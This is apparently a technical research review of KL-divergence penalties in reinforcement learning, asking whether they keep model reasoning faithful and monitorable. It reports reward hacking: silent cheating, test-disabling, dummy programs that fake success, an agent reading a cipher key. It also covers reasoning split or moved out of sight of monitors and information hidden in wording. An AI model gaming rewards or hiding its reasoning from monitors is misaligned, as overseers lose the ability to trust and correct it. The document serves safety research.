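Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Showing a grader the reasoning changed its verdicts about as little as small changes to its instructions did, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused.

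The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare disclosures. Suppose a model mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marks down only those. That is about 15 in every million responses (the review's figure is ten times too high). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its overall monitorability score. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something this worrying.

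Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident at Anthropic, where an error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The effects of exposure seem to vary a lot, because the small run that Google described for Gemini 4 Argon did make silent reward hacks much more common.

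OpenAI's rule, as worded, allows a KL penalty because no grader reads the reasoning. A stricter rule against any training term that depends on the reasoning text would forbid it. UK AISI takes the stricter view, arguing that such a penalty counts as optimizing the reasoning, so a company that says it doesn't optimize the reasoning should also report any implicit rewards. The stricter rule also covers many common practices, including length penalties, bonuses for varied word choice, and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's predictions on text the model wrote. The guided teacher used by Fu and colleagues would break the stricter rule too, though it is meant to make the reasoning more informative.

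The stricter view is more useful for deciding what developers should report. An accidentally exposed grader may affect only a small share of responses, and its verdicts may hardly depend on the reasoning. A KL penalty on all tokens acts on the reasoning in every response and always pulls it towards the same reference model. The penalty could easily have the larger effect, even though most people wouldn't call it grading.

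The stricter rule seems too broad as a ban. The reason for keeping graders away from the reasoning is that they can reward a model for looking innocent. A KL penalty does the same if the reference model's reasoning looks innocent in the situations where the trained model cheats. But if the reference model discloses its cheats, the penalty could protect disclosure. To judge which is happening, an outsider would need to know the reference model, the weight on each segment, and how often the reasoning mentioned cheats before and after training.

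### Open cheating and wider misalignment

Reasoning that describes a cheat openly may lead to more misbehaviour elsewhere. UK AISI tested its models for misbehaviour outside the coding tasks, such as disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague. Models that cheated with fully faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often as those that cheated silently. This held both for models trained without a penalty and for models trained with a penalty and a deduction for unfaithful reasoning.

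AISI suggests that a model that keeps reasoning about cheating learns a more general willingness to misbehave, while one that cheats without this reasoning learns something closer to a reflex. If so, the training that makes a reward hacker easier to monitor could also make it more dangerous.

There is little evidence for a general trade-off. In the earlier experiments, Golechha and colleagues report a combined misalignment score of 4.0% for Olmo-7B without a penalty and 4.3% with a $\beta$ of 0.02, so the penalty made almost no difference for this smaller model.

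Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding environments with no KL penalty. The model often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, yet it scored close to zero on the same family of misalignment tests.

AISI's prompts forbade cheating, so its models may have learned to disobey instructions as well as to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov also added a strongly worded ban on cheating partway through training. The model briefly obeyed and its reward dropped, but the reward recovered as the model went back to cheating. Its misalignment scores hardly changed. The choice of model may explain more of the disagreement, since GPT-OSS-120B also showed little misalignment when Golechha and colleagues trained it.

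Even if the trade-off is real, it applies only to cheating that survives training. When a model cheats openly, developers can remove the loophole, as Baker and colleagues did with the two cheats in their environments. A silent cheat can keep earning reward until somebody notices it in the outputs. Hiding cheating from a monitor in the hope that the model behaves better elsewhere would therefore be a bad trade-off.

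### How far the results apply

The strongest objection to AISI's findings is that the tasks were too easy to cheat on. Three fixed cheats worked on every problem, and the system prompt described them all, so the model did not need to search for loopholes or adapt a cheat to the problem. In more varied training, it might have to reason about each cheat, and the reward would then favour keeping that reasoning.

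But varied training doesn't always prevent simple cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single cheat would work everywhere. GPT-OSS-120B still learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success, which let it pass the tests while ignoring the problem. This cheat hadn't become dominant by the end of training, but the researchers thought it might in a longer run. The three cheats in AISI's experiments are also realistic, since Anthropic had earlier found them in its own production training environments.

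More capable models can often cheat without reasoning too. UK AISI took environments with known loopholes and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find the loopholes without writing any reasoning. The models almost always could, though they would not usually do this unprompted, because their safety training discourages it. But the test shows that the ability needed for silent cheating is common, at least for loopholes of this difficulty.

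A second weakness is that the main comparison covers only two models, each with about 32 billion parameters, and Qwen-2.5-32b had a single seed. Other models may behave differently. When Golechha and colleagues combined their system prompt with earlier training on documents about the cheats, Olmo-7B and two GPT-OSS models mentioned cheating in their reasoning roughly in step with how much they cheated, but Olmo-32B cheated without mentioning it. That comparison relied on a keyword search, so it could have missed cheating described in unusual terms, but it suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

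The GPT-OSS models also learned to write two consecutive pieces of reasoning and describe the cheat in only one. A monitor that read only the other would miss the cheat. Training code that recognized only one piece as reasoning would apply the wrong weight to the other. AISI attributes the models' behavior to retraining a model that OpenAI had already trained to reason.

Even without a KL penalty, a model may cheat without stating its intention to. Yudelson and Ivanov also trained Kimi K2.5, again with no KL penalty. It learned to cheat, most often by writing the expected answers directly into its program, but they never saw it state that it was going to. Their training included a slight length penalty, which is another implicit pressure on the reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B kept writing at length about how to cheat.

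The companies with the most capable models don't publish whether they use a KL penalty or how large it is, so nobody outside them knows how much of this applies to their models. AISI notes that DeepSeek and Kimi models have had a KL penalty or something close to it, while DAPO's designers recommend leaving it out of their variant of GRPO, which AISI used. AISI's $\beta$ of 0.02 is half the value in *DeepSeekMath* and 20 times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, but the same number can have quite different effects in different training code.

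Frontier models may also begin with more faithful reasoning than Olmo or Qwen, which would give a penalty something better to preserve. AISI's Olmo-3-32b model trained without a penalty cheats and describes its cheats, so researchers could help test this by using it as the reference model in a new run, with the penalty on the reasoning alone. If the trained model still describes its cheats, the failure to mention them in the original runs came largely from the choice of reference model. If it stops describing them, a better reference model won't be enough to make the penalty keep the reasoning faithful.

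## What anchoring the reasoning costs in capability

Anchoring the reasoning costs little if a model can improve its outputs without reasoning differently, and a great deal if it can't. The mathematics example let the answers improve on their own. Suppose instead that the model will always be right 90% of the time after careful reasoning and 30% of the time after quick reasoning. The table compares the best accuracy in the two cases when training may use up to 0.38 nats of divergence in total:

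| | Reasoning free to change | Reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can improve on their own | 84% | 81% |
| Answers improve only through better reasoning | 66% | 42% |

In the second row, the anchored model gets 42%, the same as the reference model, so the anchor removes the whole gain. Hard mathematics is probably closer to the second row, since Ye and colleagues got nearly the usual improvement without training the answer tokens.

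### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

The most common reason for removing the KL term from reasoning training is to speed up learning. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes removing it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert also says that developers of reasoning models often dropped it to help the models learn.

A penalty can slow learning by keeping the model from trying new approaches often enough. GRPO learns from the reward only when some responses in a group score higher than others. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem only if it first tries a simpler case. It does this in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds in 1% of those. A group of 16 responses then has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. If training on other problems raises the share of attempts that start with a simpler case to 60%, the chance rises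 to 9.2%. A penalty strong enough to hold that share near 10% would leave the model with far fewer successes to learn from.

When all 16 responses fail, the reward has no effect, but a penalty in the loss still pulls the model back towards the reference model's approach, even on problems where that approach doesn't work.

At the strengths developers have published, an ideal penalty would rarely rule out a new solution. A response that the reference model would write once in a million attempts adds 13.8 nats of divergence. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, the penalty is 0.55, which is less than a reward of 1. A new style that shifts 20,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01 nats each would add 200 nats, for a penalty of 8.

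Developers of large systems now worry more about a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model than about drift from the reference model. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. GLM-5's training drops a token from the update if the ratio between the two probabilities falls below 1/2 or above 2. This helps keep training stable, but it doesn't keep the reasoning close to the reference model's.

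### Which open developers use a penalty now

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a coding model that the software company JetBrains trained without a KL term. They write that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term", citing Qwen3 and OLMo 3 among others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) is an important exception. It includes a penalty in the training objective and reports, without giving numbers, that different domains benefit from different strengths. In some, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results.

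| Model or training code | Penalty against a reference model |
|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | $\beta$ = 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | $\beta$ = 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Yes, with a strength that varies by domain |
| GLM-5 (2026) | None in reasoning training |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | None |
| Kimi K2 to K3 | None, according to Lambert |
| open-instruct, the code behind some OLMo models | 0.05 as the current setting, but 0 in a published OLMo-2 run |

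Lambert says that Kimi's training recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model, whereas UK AISI says that Kimi models have had a KL penalty or something close to it. Both could be right, because Kimi's training limits how far the model can move from the version that generated the samples. This limit resembles a KL penalty but has no fixed reference.

An algorithm's name is also not enough to tell whether training used a reference penalty. DeepSeek says it trained V4 by developing separate expert models with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merging them through on-policy distillation. GRPO normally includes a reference penalty, but GLM-5 uses a version without one. Symbols can mislead too, since the $\beta$ of 2 in GLM-5's formula limits the probability ratio and is not a penalty weight.

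GLM-5's training does return to a KL objective in its final stage, which uses on-policy distillation with checkpoints from earlier stages as the teachers. Each token's advantage is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's, which gives roughly the same update as a KL penalty with no task reward. But the teachers include models already trained with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so this stage would preserve any drift in their reasoning.

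Even two published values of $\beta$ may not be comparable. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the k3 formula by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. This makes the gradient correct for the divergence at each token, so the penalty restrains large increases in probability at full strength. DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves out the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a success rate of 50%, that halves the strength of the reward, so the same $\beta$ is effectively twice as strong.

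DeepSeek used other methods to keep reasoning readable when training V3.2. It directly rewarded consistent language. It also excluded very unlikely tokens when sampling responses and applied the same exclusions when computing the update, which it found helped preserve language consistency. Training can't reinforce a strange token if the model never samples it. For R1, DeepSeek reported that its language reward slightly lowered performance. This is some evidence that keeping reasoning readable lowers performance, though the reward graded the text directly and was not a divergence penalty.

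### Relaxing the penalty where the model is unsure

Dropping the penalty everywhere may be unnecessary if only a few tokens need to change. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) tested this on addition. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct result.

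Most of the steps work the same way for longer numbers. The model tended to fail at the few points where it had to handle the extra digit, by treating the number as if it were shorter. Vassoyan and colleagues call these points critical tokens. A mistake on one nearly always led to a wrong answer, and the original model was noticeably less certain there than elsewhere.

They therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of the reference model's certainty:

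$$J^{k}\,\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad J = \frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. The exponent $k$ controls how sharply the penalty falls as the reference model becomes less certain. If a vocabulary has 16 characters and the model is split evenly between two of them, $J$ is 0.75. With $k = 10$, the penalty would be about 6% of what it is when the model is certain.

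The model learned much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. The probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its original level under the standard one, as one would expect if the standard penalty was undoing what the model had learned. The advantage held over a wide range of exponents.

This is good evidence that a uniform penalty can block exploration, but only in a very small model on a simple task. The method also depends on the reference model being unsure when it is wrong. If the reference model is confidently wrong, the penalty stays at full strength where the trained model needs to change, a weakness that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge.

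### Different limits for "knowledge" and "reasoning" tokens

In July 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*. Their method, Archer, sorts the tokens in each response by entropy. The top 20% count as reasoning tokens, and are often words that connect or redirect steps. The rest count as knowledge tokens, and include facts and the ends of words. Archer sets the threshold separately for each response because a single threshold for a whole batch could label as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as reasoning.

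Archer applies a KL weight of 0.001 to knowledge tokens and no KL penalty to reasoning tokens. It also lets the probability ratio move further for reasoning tokens before clipping applies, by 0.5 in either direction compared with 0.2 for knowledge tokens.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Archer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.8% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
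| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 61.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 68.8% | 74.6% |

On code, Archer beat GRPO by 3.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points with Qwen3-4B.

The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so these gains don't measure how much a uniform penalty hurts performance. Archer added a penalty to most tokens and did better, though its looser clipping may explain much of the gain. On a coding benchmark, accuracy ranged from 26.0% to 29.4% when only the clipping range for reasoning tokens changed.

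Changing only the KL weight on knowledge tokens had an effect of similar size:

| KL weight on knowledge tokens | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.001 | 29.4% |
| 0.005 | 26.2% |

Without a penalty, the responses quickly became less varied and more repetitive, while the stronger penalty slowed learning. Liu and colleagues also say that penalizing every token, including the reasoning tokens, slows learning and hurts the final result. This comparison can't measure that effect, because the weight on reasoning tokens was zero throughout.

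A further test suggests that most of the useful learning happens at the uncertain tokens. When Liu and colleagues excluded the knowledge tokens from the update, Qwen3-4B still reached 66.0% on mathematics, compared with 67.1% for the full method.

The case for dropping the penalty may also depend on the starting model. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, another training recipe, whose developers argue that dropping the penalty works mainly for base models without much supervised fine-tuning. A developer who wants to preserve readable reasoning usually starts from a model that has already had a lot of supervised fine-tuning, so a mild penalty may reduce its capability less than the general trend suggests.

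### Keeping the penalty on core tokens

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* also puts more of the penalty on confident text, but it treats uncertain tokens mostly as filler, whereas Archer penalizes them less because they seem to matter most for reasoning. The method scores each token by comparing its log-probability with the average for the response, then selects the short stretches with the highest scores as the core of the reasoning.

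In one example, the model writes "Wait" four times. The first two have above-average scores and introduce useful corrections. The last two score far below average, and one of them leads the model to spend 700 more tokens questioning a step it had already confirmed.

The researchers compared their selective penalty, which spares redundant tokens in over-long responses, with a second version that keeps the ordinary penalty on every token and changes the reward's contribution instead. They trained five models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the averages on four mathematics benchmarks:

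| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.8% | 5,706 |
| Selective penalty | 56.8% | 2,000 |
| Uniform penalty with a modified reward | 57.1% | 2,226 |

The uniform penalty did just as well on accuracy, so the result did not depend on lifting the penalty. The accuracy figures also slightly favor the shorter responses, because all responses were limited to 8,192 tokens. The original models often came close to that limit on hard problems, so some of their responses probably hit it before reaching an answer.

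A model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which parts of its reasoning matter. The researchers found that useful self-corrections can have low confidence scores, and that a model can be confident about repetitive errors. When they trained models to imitate reasoning with the low-scoring text removed, the models failed to learn the missing steps.

### Which tokens each goal would protect

These methods sort tokens by entropy or apparent function rather than by segment, and both kinds of token occur throughout the reasoning. Liu and colleagues even ran the Qwen3 models in a mode with no separate reasoning block. None of the three papers tested whether a monitor could use the resulting text, so their results cover only performance and efficiency.

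| Approach | Stronger penalty | Weaker or no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring for legibility | All reasoning tokens | Outputs |
| Vassoyan and colleagues | Tokens where the reference model is sure | Tokens where it is unsure |
| Archer | The 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy | The other 20% |
| Token-value method | Core tokens, and all tokens in short responses | Redundant tokens in over-long responses |

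A rule that protects confident tokens will tend to anchor answers more strongly than reasoning. In the token-value experiments, the share of tokens with above-average confidence was 3% to 20% higher in answers than in reasoning. The plan for legibility would instead anchor reasoning more strongly than answers.

The two goals partly overlap. Spelling, grammar and word endings are mostly predictable, so a penalty on low-entropy tokens helps protect them. But a strange word usually begins where several words are possible, and these methods relax the penalty there. Archer measures entropy in the text the trained model writes, so the penalty applies again once the model gives a strange word high probability. At a weight of 0.001, though, even a word that adds 11 nats is penalized by only 0.011.

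A model's disclosure that it plans to cheat is harder to protect. If the reference model mentions such a plan half the time, the choice to mention it is uncertain, and these methods would do little to preserve the disclosure. They would also do little to suppress it, which could be an improvement on a uniform penalty if the reward doesn't favour leaving the plan out. If the reference model almost never mentions such plans, it is confident at that point, and the penalty would discourage the model being trained from starting to mention them.

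Removing the KL penalty from the uncertain tokens also gives up any useful guarantee against hidden information in the reasoning. In 2,000 tokens of reasoning, Archer would leave 400 without the penalty. If each offered a choice between two equally natural wordings, together they could encode 400 yes-or-no facts without a reader noticing.

A developer could still try to combine the goals by holding confident reasoning tokens to a readable reference model and leaving some divergence budget for the uncertain ones. If the reference model makes the right choice at a critical token 10% of the time, always making that choice adds 2.3 nats. A budget of 20 nats therefore covers eight such choices, but only one unusual word of the kind that adds 11 nats. This approach might preserve much of the gain and most of the legibility, but nobody has tested it against a monitor.

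### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test would train the same model separately with each of four penalties: one uniform, one mainly on the reasoning, one mainly on the outputs, and one weighted by entropy. It would need to control at least three things.

Runs should be compared at the same total divergence, since an anchored model might score worse only because it moved less overall. Equal values of $\beta$ don't ensure equal totals, so each run should use a controller to reach the same one. Researchers should measure that total separately from the training loss, using log-ratios on fresh responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that none of the penalty arrangements it compares has an unbiased gradient when the model being trained has moved away from the one that generated the samples. Researchers should also report the divergence of each segment, since a segment's length affects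 its share of the total.

A penalty can slow learning without lowering the model's final performance. A comparison at one early step couldn't distinguish these effects, so every run should use the same number of steps and responses, and the results should include the whole learning curve. Clipping, sampling and response limits should also match, because Archer's results show that clipping alone can change the score by several points.

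Every run should use the same reward, including any terms for length or style. The reward should check answers against known solutions. If it only measures agreement between answers, anchoring the reasoning could encourage the collapse that Ye and colleagues saw, because the penalty for changing the answer becomes smaller relative to the penalty for changing the reasoning.

The researchers can't also require the runs to earn the same reward at the same step, because that is the result they want to measure. They would need to compare accuracy at equal divergence, to see how much the anchor reduces capability, and monitorability at equal accuracy, to see how much easier the anchor makes the model to monitor. Without the second comparison, a model could look easier to monitor only because it had learned less.

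In theory, a perfectly optimized uniform penalty earns the highest training reward for a given total divergence, so the first comparison should always show the unequal penalty earning less reward. If an unequal penalty did better, either it helped training find good solutions, as Vassoyan and colleagues believe theirs did, or the uniform run fell short of its optimum for some other reason.

The test should include both tasks that the reference model already reasons about well and tasks that need a new approach, since anchoring could lower the score by three points on one kind and eliminate the whole gain on the other. It should also cover abilities outside the training tasks. Lambert describes experiments in which how much a model forgot closely followed its KL divergence from the starting model, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Anchoring might therefore preserve some accuracy on old problems even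 if it reduces accuracy on new ones.

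## Tool calls and long agent runs

An agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, sometimes dozens of times before it answers. The chain rule still divides the run's divergence among its segments. But some of the text comes from the tools, and the tool calls, through which the model acts on the world, are a small part of what it writes.

### Divergence over several turns

Let $h_k$ be the transcript before turn $k$: the prompt, the model's earlier text and the earlier tool results. The model writes reasoning $z_k$ and a call $c_k$, and the environment returns a result $e_k$. The probability of the turn is

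$$\pi(z_k \mid h_k)\;\pi(c_k \mid h_k, z_k)\;P(e_k \mid h_k, z_k, c_k)$$

Replacing the trained model with the reference model changes the first two factors but not the third, because the result of a command depends on the files and programs it acts on and not on which model wrote it. The third factor therefore cancels in the log-ratio. For a run with $n$ calls, then some last reasoning and an answer $a$, the weighted penalty is

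$$\beta_r \sum_{k=1}^{n+1} \mathrm{KL}(z_k) + \beta_t \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}(c_k) + \beta_a\,\mathrm{KL}(a)$$

As with a single response, each term averages over text that the trained model produces.

Tool results still change what the reference model would write next, which can help an overseer. Suppose the trained model disables some tests without mentioning it, and the next result shows that no tests ran. If the reference model would mention this 60% of the time, saying nothing adds 0.92 nats to the penalty. Saying nothing after each later result that reveals the problem adds more, though probably less each time, because the reference model is continuing a transcript that has already ignored the problem.

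### Why training code masks tool results

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. If training code treated tool results as the model's own words, it would raise the probability of the results in successful runs, which would train the model to invent tool output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule, which is to train on the reasoning, the calls and the answer, and to give tool results and retrieved passages a weight of zero.

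*Tool-Star* (2025) reports that without this mask, the reward of a small agent with several tools quickly collapsed to −1. Earlier work on agents with a single tool had found otherwise. The paper suggests that feedback from several tools is more destabilizing, but this is a guess.

The same mask can determine where the divergence penalty applies. In *VAGEN* (2025), the training algorithm computes a KL penalty for each token the model writes and skips the environment's tokens. It adds the penalty to the reward, then carries later penalties back across the tool results to earlier tokens, so reasoning in the first turn is penalized for some of the divergence it leads to in the third. A token-by-token penalty in the loss doesn't penalize earlier tokens for later divergence, which matters more when more turns follow.

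These papers define "action" differently. In *VAGEN* and in *VerlTool* (2025), a training framework for tool use, action tokens are everything the model writes, so a penalty on them also covers the reasoning. Other papers use the term only for tool calls.

### A run with three calls

In this invented run, an agent repairs a bug:

| Turn | Reasoning tokens | Call or answer | Result tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
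| 1 | 400 | Open the source file (30 tokens) | 3,000 |
| 2 | 600 | Patch the file (90 tokens) | 60 |
| 3 | 300 | Run the tests (20 tokens) | 1,200 |
| End | 200 | Answer the user (100 tokens) | None |

The transcript has 6,000 tokens. The model wrote 1,740 of them, including 140 in tool calls. The calls make up 8% of the model's text, which is realistic, since *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured shares between 2.6% and 15.3% in four environments before training.

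Suppose the reasoning diverges from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, for a total of 15 nats, and the patch changes from a repair to a skipped test that had a 1% chance under the reference model. The skipped test adds 4.6 nats. That is only 0.003 nats per token when averaged over all the model's text, which a developer could easily miss, but 0.033 when averaged over the calls alone. If the code failed to mask the tool results and the two models' predictions of them differed by 0.01 nats per token, the results would add 42.6 nats, more than twice the divergence of everything the model wrote.

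### Choosing the weight on tool calls

A strong $\beta_t$ keeps the agent using its tools in familiar ways, which is attractive when a bad call could delete files or send a message. But the agent then learns new tools slowly. Suppose the reference model uses a new search tool at 1% of the points where it would help, and each use raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The formula for the best policy gives these rates of use:

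| $\beta_t$ | Use of the new tool |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% |

A weight that suits short runs may be much too strong for long ones, because the penalty grows with the number of calls while the reward for finishing the task stays the same. If each of 64 calls had a 1% chance under the reference model, they would add 295 nats, or a penalty of 11.8 when $\beta_t$ is 0.04. The real figure would be lower, since the reference model is more likely to search again when the transcript already contains many searches.

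A weak $\beta_t$ lets the calls change while the reasoning before them stays the same. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) come closest to testing this in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, though they used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They trained Nemotron-3.5, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, on a stronger model's successful coding runs. The training raised the probability of the stronger model's calls but not of its reasoning. A penalty with a weight of 100 discouraged any change in the probability of that reasoning.

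On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the model's score rose from 63.3% to 69.1% in the same test setup. It repeated failed steps less often, and its claims to have finished were correct 75.5% of the time, up from 69.7%. The amount of reasoning per call hardly changed. The split between segments doesn't explain the whole gain, because a run with the same split scored only 63.5%. The successful run also computed its loss on the rounded weights that users would receive, so rounding didn't erase what it had learned.

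The penalty had little effect in this experiment. It made up less than 0.5% of the loss, and Sandha and colleagues call it "a guard, not the driver". They think the reasoning changed little mainly because nothing trained it directly and the whole update was tiny. The penalty also barely increases when the model leaves out something short, such as an admission of cheating, because it applies the k3 formula to the average log-ratio over all the reasoning in a run. If one token in 2,000 became a hundred times less likely, the average would move by 0.0023 nats and the penalty would be about 0.0003.

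A language model also checked the transcripts for faults, including contradictions between the agent's plan and its commands, and found no clear change in them. This is mildly reassuring about faithfulness, but nobody tested whether a monitor could predict the new behaviour from the reasoning. No published experiment appears to both vary $\beta_t$ and measure monitorability.

### What recent agent training does

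He et al. change how strongly the reward affects each segment instead of adding a divergence penalty. They multiply the updates to reasoning tokens by 0.1 and give call tokens a weight between 1 and 1.5, with higher weights for calls where a frozen reference model is less certain. In one of their puzzle environments, this weighting raises the calls' share of the total weight from 4% to about a third.

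With PPO, an older algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each token, the method beat equal weighting in every final comparison. A 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop, a shopping task, rose from 22.7% to 36.7%. Most results also improved with GRPO, but success on a navigation task fell from 12.5% to 6.8%.

Reducing the weight on reasoning weakens the reward's pressure on it without pulling it back towards the reference model. Training on WebShop eventually collapsed when this pressure was removed completely, and a weight of 0.3 worked best. He and colleagues suggest that the task requires the model to keep improving how it compares products and rewrites searches. A strong $\beta_r$ could hurt performance on such a task for the same reason.

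*Agentic-TTT* (2026) reports that giving action tokens four times the usual weight in supervised training, before the same reinforcement learning, reduced invalid actions from 4.08% to 1.72%.

Several recent recipes for agents use a small penalty against a reference model or none at all. *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes an agent that queries databases, and *T1* (2026) and *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describe agents that work in a terminal.

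| Recipe | $\beta$ | Reported reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| *ReToolSQL* | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 after 80 steps | Without the early penalty, the agent's choices lost most of their variety within 40 steps |
| He and colleagues | 0 on three tasks; 0.001 on WebShop with GRPO | Meant to reduce collapse late in training |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0 | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward, according to Lambert |
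| *T1* | 0 | The comparison with the reference model was distorted |

He et al. used the k1 formula in the loss. If the code differentiates that formula directly, its expected gradient is zero, so the WebShop penalty may have had no useful effect.

*SWE-growth* (2026) describes a setup in which each update includes a group of runs that earn no reward and are subject only to a KL penalty against a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage. This anchors the model's behaviour on chosen tasks rather than in chosen segments of a run.

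Ivison and colleagues also did a light check for reward hacking in an agent trained without any reference penalty. They found two clear cases, both revealed by the agent's reasoning. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but read the key from the program's memory. It wrote "My current solution cheats by accessing feal_key directly", considered fixing this, and then submitted the solution. The attempts in both cases scored zero. These cases don't show how often the agent cheated without saying so, since a light check is more likely to find cheats that the model admits.

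### Reasoning outside the reasoning segment

Training code usually identifies reasoning by its format. But a model can also reason in a program comment, a planning file, a message to another agent, or a free-text tool argument such as a search query. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) recommends that companies' policies on disclosing reasoning also cover tool arguments and visible answers.

Unequal weights can encourage a model to move its reasoning into tool calls. Suppose $\beta_r$ is 0.1, $\beta_t$ is 0.01, and the reward favours a line of reasoning that diverges from the reference model by 20 nats. The penalty is 2 in the reasoning segment. If the model writes the same text as a long code comment in a tool call, the penalty is 0.2, plus about 0.05 if the reference model would start such a comment only 1% of the time.

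*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the divergence of a tool call into the choice of action and the choice of words for that action. If every wording of an action leads to the same reward and the same next state, the best policy keeps the reference model's choice of words. Comments in a call can break this condition because they stay in the transcript, where the model can use them in later turns.

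Reasoning does move between segments in practice. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with the reasoning segment left empty. The 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common per answer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. When they replaced a small part of the model's internal activity with the original model's, 75% of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the model had largely resumed its usual reasoning in the answer. A KL penalty of 0.001 didn't prevent this.

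Kojic and colleagues saw the same kind of leakage in JetBrains' coding model and penalized a list of reflection words. Responses contained an average of 7.3 of these words in the run without the penalty and 0.6 in the released version. Much of the difference came from shorter responses, since the rate per 1,000 characters fell only from 0.75 to 0.21. Counting listed words also can't show whether the model stopped reasoning in its answers or used different words to do it.

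Each kind of misplaced reasoning creates a different problem for segment weights:

| Text | Weight it gets by format | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in code | $\beta_t$ | One call contains both reasoning and action |
| Plan saved to a file | $\beta_t$ when the model writes it | The mask hides it when the model reads it back |
| Message to another agent | $\beta_t$ | The other agent's training treats it as a tool result |
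| Free-text argument | $\beta_t$ | The text may be both a request and a plan |

Messages between agents can also prevent the cancellation in the formula. If both agents are copies of the model being trained, each agent's "environment" changes as the model does. The developer then has to count each message's divergence in the run of the agent that wrote it.

Setting $\beta_t$ equal to $\beta_r$ would remove the incentive to move reasoning into calls, but it would also slow the learning of new tools. For code, a developer could use a parser to find the comments and apply $\beta_r$ to them. Reasoning is harder to separate from the rest of a message or search query. Whatever the weights, a monitor that reads the whole transcript misses less than one that reads only the official reasoning.

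### Drift between the sampler and the trainer

GLM-5's training drops tokens on which two current copies of the model disagree too much. One copy, the sampler, runs on fast software and writes the transcripts. The other, the trainer, computes the updates. *T1* divides their disagreement on a token into two parts, which amount to

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}^{\text{old}}} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{old}}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}^{\text{old}}}$$

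The first part comes from model updates made after the sampler generated the text. The second comes from differences in software, such as the order of arithmetic operations. Long runs make both worse. According to Lambert, instability in *Tmax* increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

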